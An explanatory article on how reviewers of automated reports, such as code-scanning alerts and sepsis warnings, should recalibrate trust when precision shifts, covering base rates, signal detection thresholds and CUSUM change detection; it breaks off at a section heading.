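# How reviewers calibrate trust when an automated reporter's precision suddenly changes

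## What precision measures and what a reviewer has to decide

Many organisations run software that looks for problems and reports what it finds. Code checkers warn programmers of security flaws, hospital systems warn nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and filters pick out images that may be illegal. Any such system is an automated reporter, and so is a person who merely passes on a system's output, for instance by pasting a chatbot's findings into a bug report. The reviewer decides whether each report is true. Reviewers usually have some sense of how often reports of this kind have been right, which affects how much evidence they want before they accept the next one. If the share of true reports changes without anyone telling them, they may go on accepting reports too readily after a drop, or rejecting good ones after a rise.

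### A queue of code warnings

CodeQL, an automated checker, scans the code of a project hosted on GitHub and lists alerts for the programmer who maintains it. According to GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts*, the programmer can close an alert by fixing the code or by dismissing the alert with a recorded reason, and should explore it before dismissing it. The programmer can therefore accept a report, investigate it or dismiss it. Investigating takes time. Dismissing is quick, and the programmer can clear a whole batch at once, but the same code will not set off the alert again, so a wrong dismissal may leave a flaw in place for good.

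Suppose the checker files 100 alerts and 67 of them point to real flaws. Its precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is 67%. Recall, or hit rate, is the share of all real flaws in the code that the checker reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pieces of code that it reports. People often confuse this with the share of reports that are false, which is 33% here, but the false-alarm rate may be far smaller. The base rate is the share of real flaws among everything the checker examines.

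Programmers can't observe a checker's precision directly. A team can count the checker's confirmed rate, the share of reports that its reviewers accepted as true, but that also depends on the reviewers. GitHub's examples of alerts to dismiss include real errors, such as one in code used only for testing and one that would take more effort to fix than the fix is worth. In August 2026, GitHub also added a dismissal reason called "Mitigated", which *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) reserves for vulnerabilities that remain in the code while something outside it, such as a firewall, reduces the risk. A team that counts every dismissal as a false report will therefore underestimate the checker's precision.

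Reviewers also disagree about what is true. In one of the five groups of clinicians in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs who judged the same alerts agreed on only 61% to 73% of them. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The confirmed rate can change with the reviewer even when precision doesn't. If precision stays at 67%, a reviewer who accepts 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones will confirm 67% of all reports, which matches the precision only by coincidence. A stricter reviewer who accepts 70% of true reports and 2% of false ones will confirm 48%. Someone who saw only the two confirmed rates might conclude that the checker had got much worse. Published confirmed rates, such as those for vulnerability reports to the open-source project curl, could mislead in the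 same way.

### Getting precision from the base rate

Call the base rate *b*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Of everything the tool examines, a share *b* × *h* is both true and reported, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is false and reported all the same. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a report is true equal the odds before the report, *b* / (1 − *b*), multiplied by *h* / *f*. Precision changes with the balance between true and false cases. The hit rate and false-alarm rate do not, as Williams (2020) points out in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, because the hit rate is calculated only from the true cases and the false-alarm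 rate only from the false ones.

For example, a tool with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% might examine 10,000 cases, first at a base rate of 10% and then at 1%.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| True reports | 900 | 90 |
| False reports | 450 | 495 |
| All reports | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Missed cases among those not reported | 1.2% | 0.1% |
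| Accuracy (share of all cases classified correctly) | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The tool is identical in both columns. At the lower base rate, the number of false reports is almost unchanged, but there are far fewer true ones. A reviewer has to look at an average of 1.5 reports to find a real case at the higher base rate, and 6.5 at the lower one. The queue has also shrunk by more than half, which a busy reviewer could easily mistake for good news.

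The effect is much stronger when events are rarer. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result is right about 1% of the time. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector catches every break-in and falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are true. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson believed, but did not test, that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms altogether at such low precision.

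In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration used the same arithmetic to warn laboratories about coronavirus tests with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The agency calculated that 20% of positive results would be false if one person in ten was infected, and 96% if one in a thousand was, MedTech Dive reported.

A precision figure from a vendor's trial therefore does not apply where the base rate is different. The example tool would have 95% precision on a test set in which half the cases were true. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision against the base rate for this reason, and gives the example of a classifier with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. By the formula, its precision is above 99% when half the cases are true and about 6% when one in 10,000 is.

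### Accuracy, or "reliability", is a different number

Many laboratory experiments describe an automated aid by its "reliability", which usually means accuracy, the share of all cases, reported or not, that the aid gets right. Accuracy can reveal little about how often reports are correct. In the last row of the table, accuracy rose slightly while precision fell from 67% to 15%, because when true cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the cases the aid correctly leaves unreported. At a base rate of 1%, a tool that never reported anything would be 99% accurate.

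Two aids can also have the same accuracy but different precision. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people search sonar images for mines with an aid that was right on 83% of trials in both of its settings. Half of each block of 100 images held a mine. In one setting the aid found 39 mines and raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 87%. In the other it found 45 and raised 12, a precision of 79%. The aid's sensitivity, its underlying ability to tell mines from seabed, was also the same in both. An experimenter who keeps reliability constant may therefore still have changed how likely a report is to be correct. If reliability is said to fall from 90% to 70%, readers can't tell from those figures how much precision fell, or whether it fell at all.

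### What makes precision change suddenly

Software updates are the most obvious cause of a sudden change in precision. GitHub's release notes, *CodeQL 2.25.2* (2026), list some changes that remove alerts and others that add them. One Java rule stopped flagging a set of modern encryption methods as possibly insecure, which removes false alerts. Several rules began checking an additional kind of function call, which adds alerts of unstated quality. The notes are public but give no precision figures, and a programmer who does not read them will only see a different mix of alerts in the queue.

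Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems that replaced the first version of Epic's widely used sepsis model with the second. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 7% to 14% for the old model and 13% to 26% for the new one. The hospitals changed nothing else about how staff handled alerts. The change in precision was real, but the study did not measure how clinicians' trust responded.

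Precision can also change because somebody moves the reporting threshold, which is how suspicious something must look before a tool reports it. The two settings in the sonar experiment differed only in this threshold. CodeQL's rules carry a precision label, and the software consultancy Tweag (2025) shows a standard configuration file that admits only security rules labelled "high" or "very-high". Admitting rules with the next label down would lengthen the queue and, if the labels are right, lower its precision. Raising the threshold usually shortens the queue and raises precision, but with diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a target profile on enough attributes. When the system requires more matches, it flags fewer innocent people, but past a certain point it also starts to miss real targets, and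 precision levels off or climbs more slowly.

A shift in the base rate can change precision even if no one changes the tool. The four hospital systems show how large the effect can be, although the comparison is between places rather than over time. The new sepsis model separated septic from other patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but its precision there was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common, the model separated them less well but its precision was 26%. With Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's hit and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 50%.

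That last figure assumes that the two rates would stay the same, and in practice they may not. New patients can be harder to classify as well as more or less likely to be ill. The first wave of COVID-19 probably brought both kinds of change at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off Epic's sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether precision had fallen. The surge in alerts is not by itself evidence that it had, since the remaining patients were sicker on average.

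When people send the reports, overall precision depends on the mix of senders. Suppose experienced researchers send a project 50 reports a month, of which 80% are true, and newcomers using a chatbot send 10, of which 10% are true. Overall precision is 68%. If the newcomers start sending 150 reports a month, it falls to 28%, though neither group has become less careful. A reviewer who can't tell the groups apart sees only the overall drop, not that each group's precision has stayed the same.

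Finally, someone may redefine what counts as a correct prediction. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, Wong, Currey and colleagues scored the same predictions against different time limits. Precision was 13% to 26% when sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay counted, but 2% to 4% when only sepsis within four hours did. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for the older version in two emergency departments. About 31% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis, but precision with a six-hour window was 7.6%. A doctor deciding whom to treat now could reasonably call an alert false while a nurse keeping a watch list reasonably calls the same alert correct.

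### Trust, compliance and reliance

A reviewer's trust in a reporter is separate from what the reviewer does with its reports. Lee and See's influential review, *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. For a reviewer, that means expecting the reporter to be right. Beliefs about a system influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the system, and that intention influences action, but factors such as workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. A programmer may trust a checker and still dismiss its alerts on the day of a deadline. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information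 about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A reviewer with poor resolution can look well calibrated for months if precision happens to stay near the level they believe it to be, then be badly wrong the week after it shifts. Not everyone uses these terms the same way, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

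Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested a distinction between compliance, which is acting on a report when one arrives, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none does. Most later alarm research has kept this distinction, though Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation. Both terms describe observable behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither implies trust as the cause. In Meyer's experiment, students did a detection task with a warning light. They partly adjusted to how informative the light was, but kept responding to an uninformative one until the end. Validity differed between conditions but stayed constant within each, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when it changes.

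The two behaviours can require opposite corrections. In the worked example, when the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, a reported case becomes much less likely to be real, and the chance that an unreported case is real also falls, from 1.2% to 0.1%. A reviewer who adjusted correctly would demand more evidence before accepting a report (signal detection theory has a formula for how much) and worry less about unreported cases. A reviewer who simply lost faith in the tool would also demand more evidence for reports, but might start searching the unreported cases by hand, even though fewer of them would now be real.

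## Signal detection theory: where the acceptance threshold should sit

Under idealised conditions, signal detection theory shows exactly how much more evidence a reviewer should demand when precision falls. The theory covers any decision between two possibilities on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. In its terms, true reports are the "signal" a reviewer is trying to detect, and false reports are "noise".

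### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a programmer reads each alert from a code checker and scores how much it looks like a real flaw. True alerts usually score higher than false ones, but some real flaws look harmless and some harmless code looks dangerous. On a graph, the scores of many true alerts would form a bell curve, and the scores of the false alerts would form another, further to the left and overlapping the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* traces this picture back to Gauss, who worked out how errors in physical measurement vary around a true value.

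In the basic version of the theory, the two curves are equally wide and two numbers describe the reviewer. The first is sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell true reports from false ones. With a d′ of 2, a reviewer who drew the line halfway between the centres would judge 84% of each kind correctly.

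The second number is the criterion, or acceptance threshold, which is the score above which the reviewer accepts a report. It is measured here from the midpoint between the two curves, so a negative threshold is lenient and a positive one is strict. With a stricter threshold, the reviewer accepts fewer false reports but rejects more true ones. Only a higher d′ can reduce both kinds of error at once.

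### The formula for the best threshold

At any score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the true-report curve divided by the height of the false-report curve. A ratio of 3 means that a true report is three times as likely as a false one to look like this. The reviewer should accept a report if its likelihood ratio is higher than

β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of accepting a false report / cost of rejecting a true one]

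where *p* is precision. The first bracket is the odds that a report is false before the reviewer has looked at it.

The formula comes from comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting a report. Let *q* be the probability that the report is true, given what the reviewer has read in it. Accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability *q*. Accepting therefore has the lower expected cost when the odds *q* / (1 − *q*) are higher than the cost ratio in the second bracket. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal *p* / (1 − *p*) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and rearranging gives β*.

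In the textbook formula, *p* is the base rate, because the person is searching alone. A reviewer, however, judges a case that the tool has already examined and reported. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) therefore replaces the base rate with the probability of a signal given an alarm, which is the tool's precision. The paper also defines each cost as a difference between two outcomes. For example, the cost of accepting a false alert is how much worse off the programmer is than if they had dismissed it.

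The position of the threshold on the score scale follows in one more step, which *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives as

*c** = ln(β*) / d′

When precision fell from 67% to 15% in the earlier worked example, the odds that a report was true fell by a factor of 11, so the reviewer should have required evidence 11 times as strong to accept one. When the four US health systems replaced their sepsis model, precision roughly doubled, and so did the odds. If the consequences of each decision had stayed the same, clinicians could have acted on an alert with evidence of their own about half as strong as before.

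### What happens if the reviewer doesn't adjust

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 for whom both kinds of mistake are equally costly. At 80% precision, the odds that a report is false are 1 to 4, so β* is 0.25 and the best threshold is 0.69 below the midpoint. The reviewer should accept even some reports that look more like false ones. At 20% precision, β* is 4 and the best threshold is 0.69 above the midpoint. For every 100 reports, the expected errors are:

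| Reviewer's threshold | Errors at 80% precision | Errors at 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.69 below midpoint) | 11.2 (3.6 true rejected, 7.6 false accepted) | 31.3 (0.9 true rejected, 30.4 false accepted) |
| Midpoint | 15.9 (12.7 true rejected, 3.2 false accepted) | 15.9 (3.2 true rejected, 12.7 false accepted) |
| Strict (0.69 above midpoint) | 31.3 (30.4 true rejected, 0.9 false accepted) | 11.2 (7.6 true rejected, 3.6 false accepted) |

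If precision drops from 80% to 20% and the reviewer keeps the lenient threshold, errors rise from about 11 to about 31 per 100 reports, and nearly all of them are false reports accepted. A reviewer who rejected every report unread would make only 20 errors. Moving to the strict threshold brings errors back to about 11.

A reviewer who is used to 20% precision and keeps the strict threshold after an unnoticed rise to 80% also makes about 31 errors, nearly all of them rejections of true reports. These errors are harder to discover, because a programmer who accepts a false alert will probably find out while trying to fix it, but a dismissed alert is not shown again.

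The confirmed rate would understate either change. With the lenient threshold, the reviewer confirms 84% of reports before the drop and 49% after it. A manager who saw the 49% might think half the reports were still good, when four in five were false. With the strict threshold, the confirmed rate rises from 16% to 51% when precision rises from 20% to 80%.

After the drop in precision, moving the lenient threshold only to the midpoint, half the ideal distance, cuts errors from 31 to 16, about three quarters of the possible improvement. This matters because people tend to move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls "sluggish".

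Reviewers who are worse at telling true reports from false ones need to move their threshold further, because the formula divides by d′. With a d′ of 1, the best threshold moves from 1.39 below the midpoint to 1.39 above it, twice as far as with a d′ of 2. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 who keeps the old threshold makes 66 errors per 100 reports after the drop, compared with 19 after a full adjustment. With a d′ of 3, the figures are 12 and 5. A sudden change in precision is therefore most dangerous for reviewers who have little evidence of their own and have been relying on the tool's track record.

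### Unequal costs

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose rejecting a true security report is four times as bad as accepting a false one. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best threshold is then 1.39 below the midpoint at 80% precision and exactly at the midpoint at 20%. Both thresholds are more lenient than they would be if the mistakes were equally harmful. They shift by the same amount, so the relative harm doesn't affect how far the threshold should move when precision changes.

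The relative weights of the two errors affect which failure to adjust is worse. If a false acceptance counts as 1 and a false rejection as 4, a reviewer who keeps the old threshold after precision drops from 80% to 20% has a loss of 53 per 100 reports, compared with 25 after adjusting. When precision rises from 20% to 80%, the loss is 54 without adjusting and 16 with it. With these weights, missing an improvement is worse than missing a deterioration, although a drop in precision is the more obvious worry.

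*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example in which one case in five is real and missing a real case is one and a half times as bad as accepting a false one. Without a tool, a person should accept a case only if its likelihood ratio is above about 2.7. A report from a tool with 72% precision lowers that threshold to about 0.26. But the person has seen evidence that is about 30 times as likely for a harmless case as for a real one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. Even with the report, the probability that the case is real is only 8%, so rejecting it is the right decision, although the case in the example turns out to be real. An organisation that judged reviewers by individual outcomes would unfairly blame this one.

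### Limited reviewing time

A single threshold leaves out the option of investigating. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The system accepts cases above the upper one and rejects cases below the lower one, and people review only the cases in between. The same idea works for a reviewer who can take a quick look at a report and then accept it, dismiss it or investigate it fully.

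Suppose that an investigation always reveals the truth and that either kind of mistake is five times as bad as the effort of investigating. The reviewer should then investigate whenever the better of the two quick decisions has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. With a d′ of 2 and 80% precision, this means investigating reports that score from 1.39 standard deviations below the midpoint up to the midpoint. If precision is 20%, the band runs from the midpoint to 1.39 standard deviations above it, and it still contains 22 of every 100 reports.

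A reviewer who kept the old band after the drop would investigate 42 reports instead of 22 and still make 13 mistakes instead of 4. With time for only 22 investigations, the reviewer would leave 20 reports undecided. The extra investigations are mainly of false reports that the reviewer should now dismiss quickly. When time is short, each investigation also does more harm because it takes time from other work, so the band should shrink. Once an investigation does half as much harm as a mistake, the band disappears and the reviewer is back to a single threshold.

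### A machine and a person in sequence

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where a machine raises alarms and a person checks them. They treated the machine and the person as two detectors whose noisy information partly overlaps. Designers usually set the alarm threshold for the best balance of detections and false alarms by the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold isn't the best for the machine and the person together, and that adjusting it to the person's workload could bring large gains.

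A numerical example shows why reviewers need to know when the machine's threshold changes. Suppose a machine examines 1,000 cases, 100 of them real, and both the machine and the reviewer have a d′ of 2. With its threshold set to minimize its own errors, the machine reports 62 cases with a precision of 74%. After the reviewer checks them using the best threshold for that precision, 62 errors remain, mostly real cases that the machine never reported. If engineers lower the machine's threshold to the midpoint between its signal and noise distributions, it reports 227 cases and precision falls to 37%. A reviewer who adjusts to the new precision reduces the total to 50 errors. A reviewer who doesn't know about the change and keeps the old threshold ends up with 67, more than before the change.

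Also in 1985, Robinson and Sorkin published the contingent criterion model, which describes how a person should respond to the machine. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) explains that the machine gives its judgement first and the person then chooses a threshold that depends on it. The person should be more lenient after a report and stricter when the machine has reported nothing. Precision determines the first threshold, which corresponds to compliance, and the share of real cases among those not reported determines the second, which corresponds to reliance.

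The two thresholds should move differently depending on why precision fell:

- If the base rate falls, both thresholds should rise by the same amount, and the gap between them should stay the same.
- If engineers lower the tool's reporting threshold, as in the example above, both should also rise. Reports are weaker evidence than before, but silence is more reassuring.
- If the tool itself becomes worse at telling true cases from false ones, the threshold after a report should rise and the threshold after silence should fall.

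Searching the unreported cases by hand is therefore the right response if the tool has deteriorated, but a mistake if real cases have become rarer. Reviewers can't tell which has happened from the precision figure alone.

Douer and Meyer use the gap between the two thresholds to measure how much weight people give a tool, since someone who ignores the tool will have no gap. The gap is weaker evidence of how people reach their decisions. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that tends to agree with the tool would produce a gap, including tossing a coin whenever the person and the tool disagree. They had people judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared people's performance with the predictions of seven models, and the two least efficient models came closest. The aid's accuracy was constant,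 so the experiments don't show whether people change strategy when accuracy changes.

### Human oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. Their "signal" is an AI error, meaning an inaccurate or unfair output, so the threshold is for objecting to an output. This reverses the direction used above, so a reviewer who is lenient about accepting reports is strict about objecting to them. They argue that oversight only works if people reliably detect errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both their sensitivity and their readiness to object.

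The two problems call for different remedies. Of the 31 errors that the unadjusted reviewer made after the drop, about 20 came from the outdated threshold and 11 would have remained with the best one. Telling the reviewer the new precision could remove the 20, but only better evidence or skill could reduce the 11. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides people's losses into those from following an AI too often or too rarely and those from following it in the wrong cases. Counting how often people accept bad advice does not separate the two.

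People's thresholds can also change while their overall accuracy stays similar. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present, lowering their threshold by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations compared with working alone. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups. Knowledge of the task made people better at distinguishing present themes from absent ones but did not prevent the shift in threshold.

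Benk and Miller treat the shift as a bias and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. The formula doesn't support stability as a general aim, because a reviewer's threshold should move when precision or costs change. But a stable threshold is defensible when the reviewer has no idea what the precision is. In the table above, a reviewer who stays at the midpoint makes 16 errors at either level of precision, compared with 11 for a well-informed reviewer and 31 for one who has adapted to the wrong level.

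For unfair outputs, people first have to agree on what counts as an error, and Langer and colleagues accept that an overseer must choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an employer's overseers would have to adopt that definition of fairness. If they used a different one, the employer and the vendor would calculate different precision values and therefore different optimal thresholds.

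### Where the assumptions fail

A reviewer must know the odds to use the formula. Douer and Meyer say their model assumes perfect rationality and perfect knowledge of the tool's properties. After an unannounced change, the reviewer no longer has that knowledge and needs time to learn the new precision. The theory gives the best threshold before and after the change, but not how quickly a reviewer could sensibly move from one to the other.

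It also treats d′ as fixed, although whatever changes precision may change d′ too. False reports written with chatbots, for example, may be more fluent and detailed than earlier ones, and so harder to tell from true ones. Suppose precision falls to 20% while the reviewer's d′ falls unnoticed from 2 to 1. A reviewer who corrects for precision but still assumes a d′ of 2 will place the threshold 0.69 above the midpoint and make about 21 errors per 100 reports, one more than if they had rejected everything unread. Even the best threshold would give 19, so reading the reports would hardly be worth the time.

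The last assumption, that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the tool's, often fails. A code checker may wrongly flag a line because it seems to handle untrusted input, and a programmer who reads only that line may make the same mistake. False reports reach the reviewer because they have the features the tool looks for, so a reviewer who looks at the same features will find them convincing too and will double-count evidence that the precision figure already includes. In the extreme case, the reviewer has only the tool's verdict to go on. If wrongly accepting a report is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best policy is then to accept every report when precision is above 50% and reject every report when it is below.

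An automated aid helps a person less when both rely on the same evidence. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation, from Meyer and Kuchar, for the best that a person can do with a well-tuned aid. If each has a d′ of 2, their combined d′ is about 2.6 when their evidence is independent and 2 when it is identical. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of sharing by giving a person and an alarm information that was independent, partly shared or fully shared, while the person also did a tracking task. The more information they shared, the worse they were together at detecting problems. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when much of the information was shared, which Elvers and Elrif thought was the more realistic situation.

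A reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the tool's still has to recognise when to overrule it. Carragher and Hancock (2022) had people compare pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. People did better with the system than alone, but never as well as the system by itself. In one version, the system made mistakes only on the pairs that people found easiest, which they got right more than 89% of the time unaided. People still often failed to correct those mistakes, and they overruled the system on many other pairs where it was right.

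## Statistics: how many checked reports it takes to notice a change

After an unannounced change, a reviewer has to estimate the new precision from how recent reports turned out. Statisticians have studied problems like this since the 1920s, originally to detect when a factory's products had become worse (Wang and Xie, *Sequential change-point detection*, 2022). Their statistical methods show how fast a reviewer with perfect records could notice a change, which gives a benchmark for real reviewers.

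A checked report is one that somebody has established to be true or false, for instance by reproducing the flaw it describes. Checked reports form a sequence of true and false outcomes in the order they arrive.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a code checker has had a precision of 80%, and a programmer suspects that it has dropped to 40%. False reports are three times as likely at the lower precision (60% against 20%), and true reports are half as likely (40% against 80%). Each false report therefore triples the odds that precision has dropped, and each true one halves them.

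Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians use the natural logarithms of these factors. A false report adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio, and a true report subtracts ln 2, or 0.69. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 20, or about 3.0.

While precision is still 80%, the total falls by an average of 0.33 per report. After the drop, it rises by an average of 0.38. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, builds its methods on this reversal. But the programmer doesn't know when the drop happened, and the total may have been falling for months before it. After 100 reports at 80% precision, the total would be at about −33, and it would need nearly 90 reports at the new precision to get back to zero.

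The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the score go below zero:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After each checked report, add 1.10 if it was false or subtract 0.69 if it was true.
3. If the score is now negative, reset it to 0.
4. If the score is above 3.0, conclude that precision has dropped.

Seven checked reports might go like this:

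| Checked report | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0 (reset from −0.69) |
| 2 | False | 1.10 |
| 3 | True | 0.41 |
| 4 | False | 1.50 |
| 5 | False | 2.60 |
| 6 | True | 1.91 |
| 7 | False | 3.01 |

The seventh report takes the score past the threshold. Three false reports in a row would also have been enough. The programmer would reverse the signs to detect a rise from 40% to 80%, and would keep two scores to watch for both changes.

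### From evidence to waiting time

Dividing the threshold by the average evidence per report gives a rough estimate of the delay:

checked reports needed ≈ ln(20) / average evidence per checked report

If precision changes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the average evidence is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the new stream from the old one. Wang and Xie give a theorem that when false alarms must be very rare, no detector can have a much shorter worst-case delay than this kind of calculation implies.

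When precision falls from 80% to 40%, the average evidence per checked report is 0.4 × (−0.69) + 0.6 × 1.10, or 0.38, so the programmer needs to check about 8 reports to notice the change. A rise from 40% to 80% takes about 9. If the programmer checks only a random one in ten, about 80 reports have to arrive before the fall is noticeable, and about 90 before the rise is.

Changes at low precision take much longer to notice. A fall from 15% to 5% takes about 59 checked reports, even though the share of true reports drops by two thirds. Most reports are false both before and after the change, so each false one adds only 0.11 to the score. Reaching the threshold would take 27 false reports in a row, and a single true report cancels about ten of them. A rise from 5% to 15% takes about 43 checked reports, because each true report is strong evidence of a rise and true reports have become more common.

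The table converts these figures into weeks. The examples borrow their rates from the history of the open-source project curl.

| Change in precision | Checked reports needed | 3 reports a week, all checked | 1 report a day, all checked | 3 a week, one in ten checked | 1 a day, one in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 8 | 3 weeks | 1 week | 26 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 40% to 80% | 9 | 3 weeks | 1 week | 30 weeks | 13 weeks |
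| 15% to 5% | 59 | 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 197 weeks | 84 weeks |
| 5% to 15% | 43 | 14 weeks | 6 weeks | 142 weeks | 61 weeks |

A small project that gets three reports a week and checks one in ten would need almost four years to notice that precision had fallen from 15% to 5%, and precision would probably have changed again by then.

For large changes, the delay does little harm if the reviewer checks every report. Suppose the reviewer from the previous section with a d′ of 2, for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, keeps the old threshold after precision falls from 80% to 40%. The reviewer then makes about 9 more mistakes per 100 reports, which is less than one over 8 reports but about seven over 80.

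The sample also has to be random. If a programmer checks whichever reports look most interesting, the share of true ones may change because the programmer's taste has changed.

### What the approximation leaves out

The estimate leaves out overshoot. The score moves in jumps and usually lands somewhat above the threshold, so the true delay can be longer than estimated. When precision falls from 80% to 40%, each jump is at most 1.10, so overshoot can add at most three reports.

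Ignoring false alarms is a bigger problem. Someone who checks the score after every report has many chances to mistake a run of bad luck for a real change. Wang and Xie show that a threshold of ln 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 checked reports between false alarms. In the 80% to 40% example, the actual average is about 100. At one checked report a day, the programmer would still wrongly conclude about every three months that a steady tool had got worse.

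A stricter threshold delays detection only a little when the change is large. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated 20,000 streams for each of many possible changes, with thresholds that gave roughly one false alarm per 500 checks. CUSUM took an average of 10.3 checks to detect a change equivalent to a fall in precision from 80% to 40%, and 11.4 to detect the reverse.

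Evidence of 20 to 1 produces final odds of 20 to 1 only if the reviewer thought beforehand that a change was as likely as not. If the reviewer gave it a chance of 1 in 100, the same evidence raises that to only 17%. Reaching final odds of 20 to 1 would then take about 20 checked reports instead of 8. A sensible reviewer who considers sudden changes rare will therefore react slowly, and an observer could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

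All these figures assume that the reviewer knows the old precision and the size of the change to look for. Ross and colleagues also tested a method that had to learn the old rate from the outcomes it received. For a change equivalent to a fall from 90% to 80%, this method needed about 163 checks when 50 outcomes came before the change, and 56 when 300 did. CUSUM, given the correct old precision and size of change, needed 44.

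Assuming the wrong precision levels can be worse than assuming none. When Ross and colleagues set CUSUM to look for the equivalent of a fall from 80% to 70%, it took 497 checks to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. That is about as long as the wait for a false alarm, because CUSUM was set to treat 80% as normal. A reviewer who has always underestimated a good tool could miss a decline in the same way.

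Checks can also be mistaken, as the disagreements between clinicians in the first section suggest. If one check in ten gives the wrong answer, noticing the fall from 80% to 40% takes about 13 checked reports instead of 8. Noticing the fall from 15% to 5% takes about 145 instead of 59.

### Distrust cuts off the evidence

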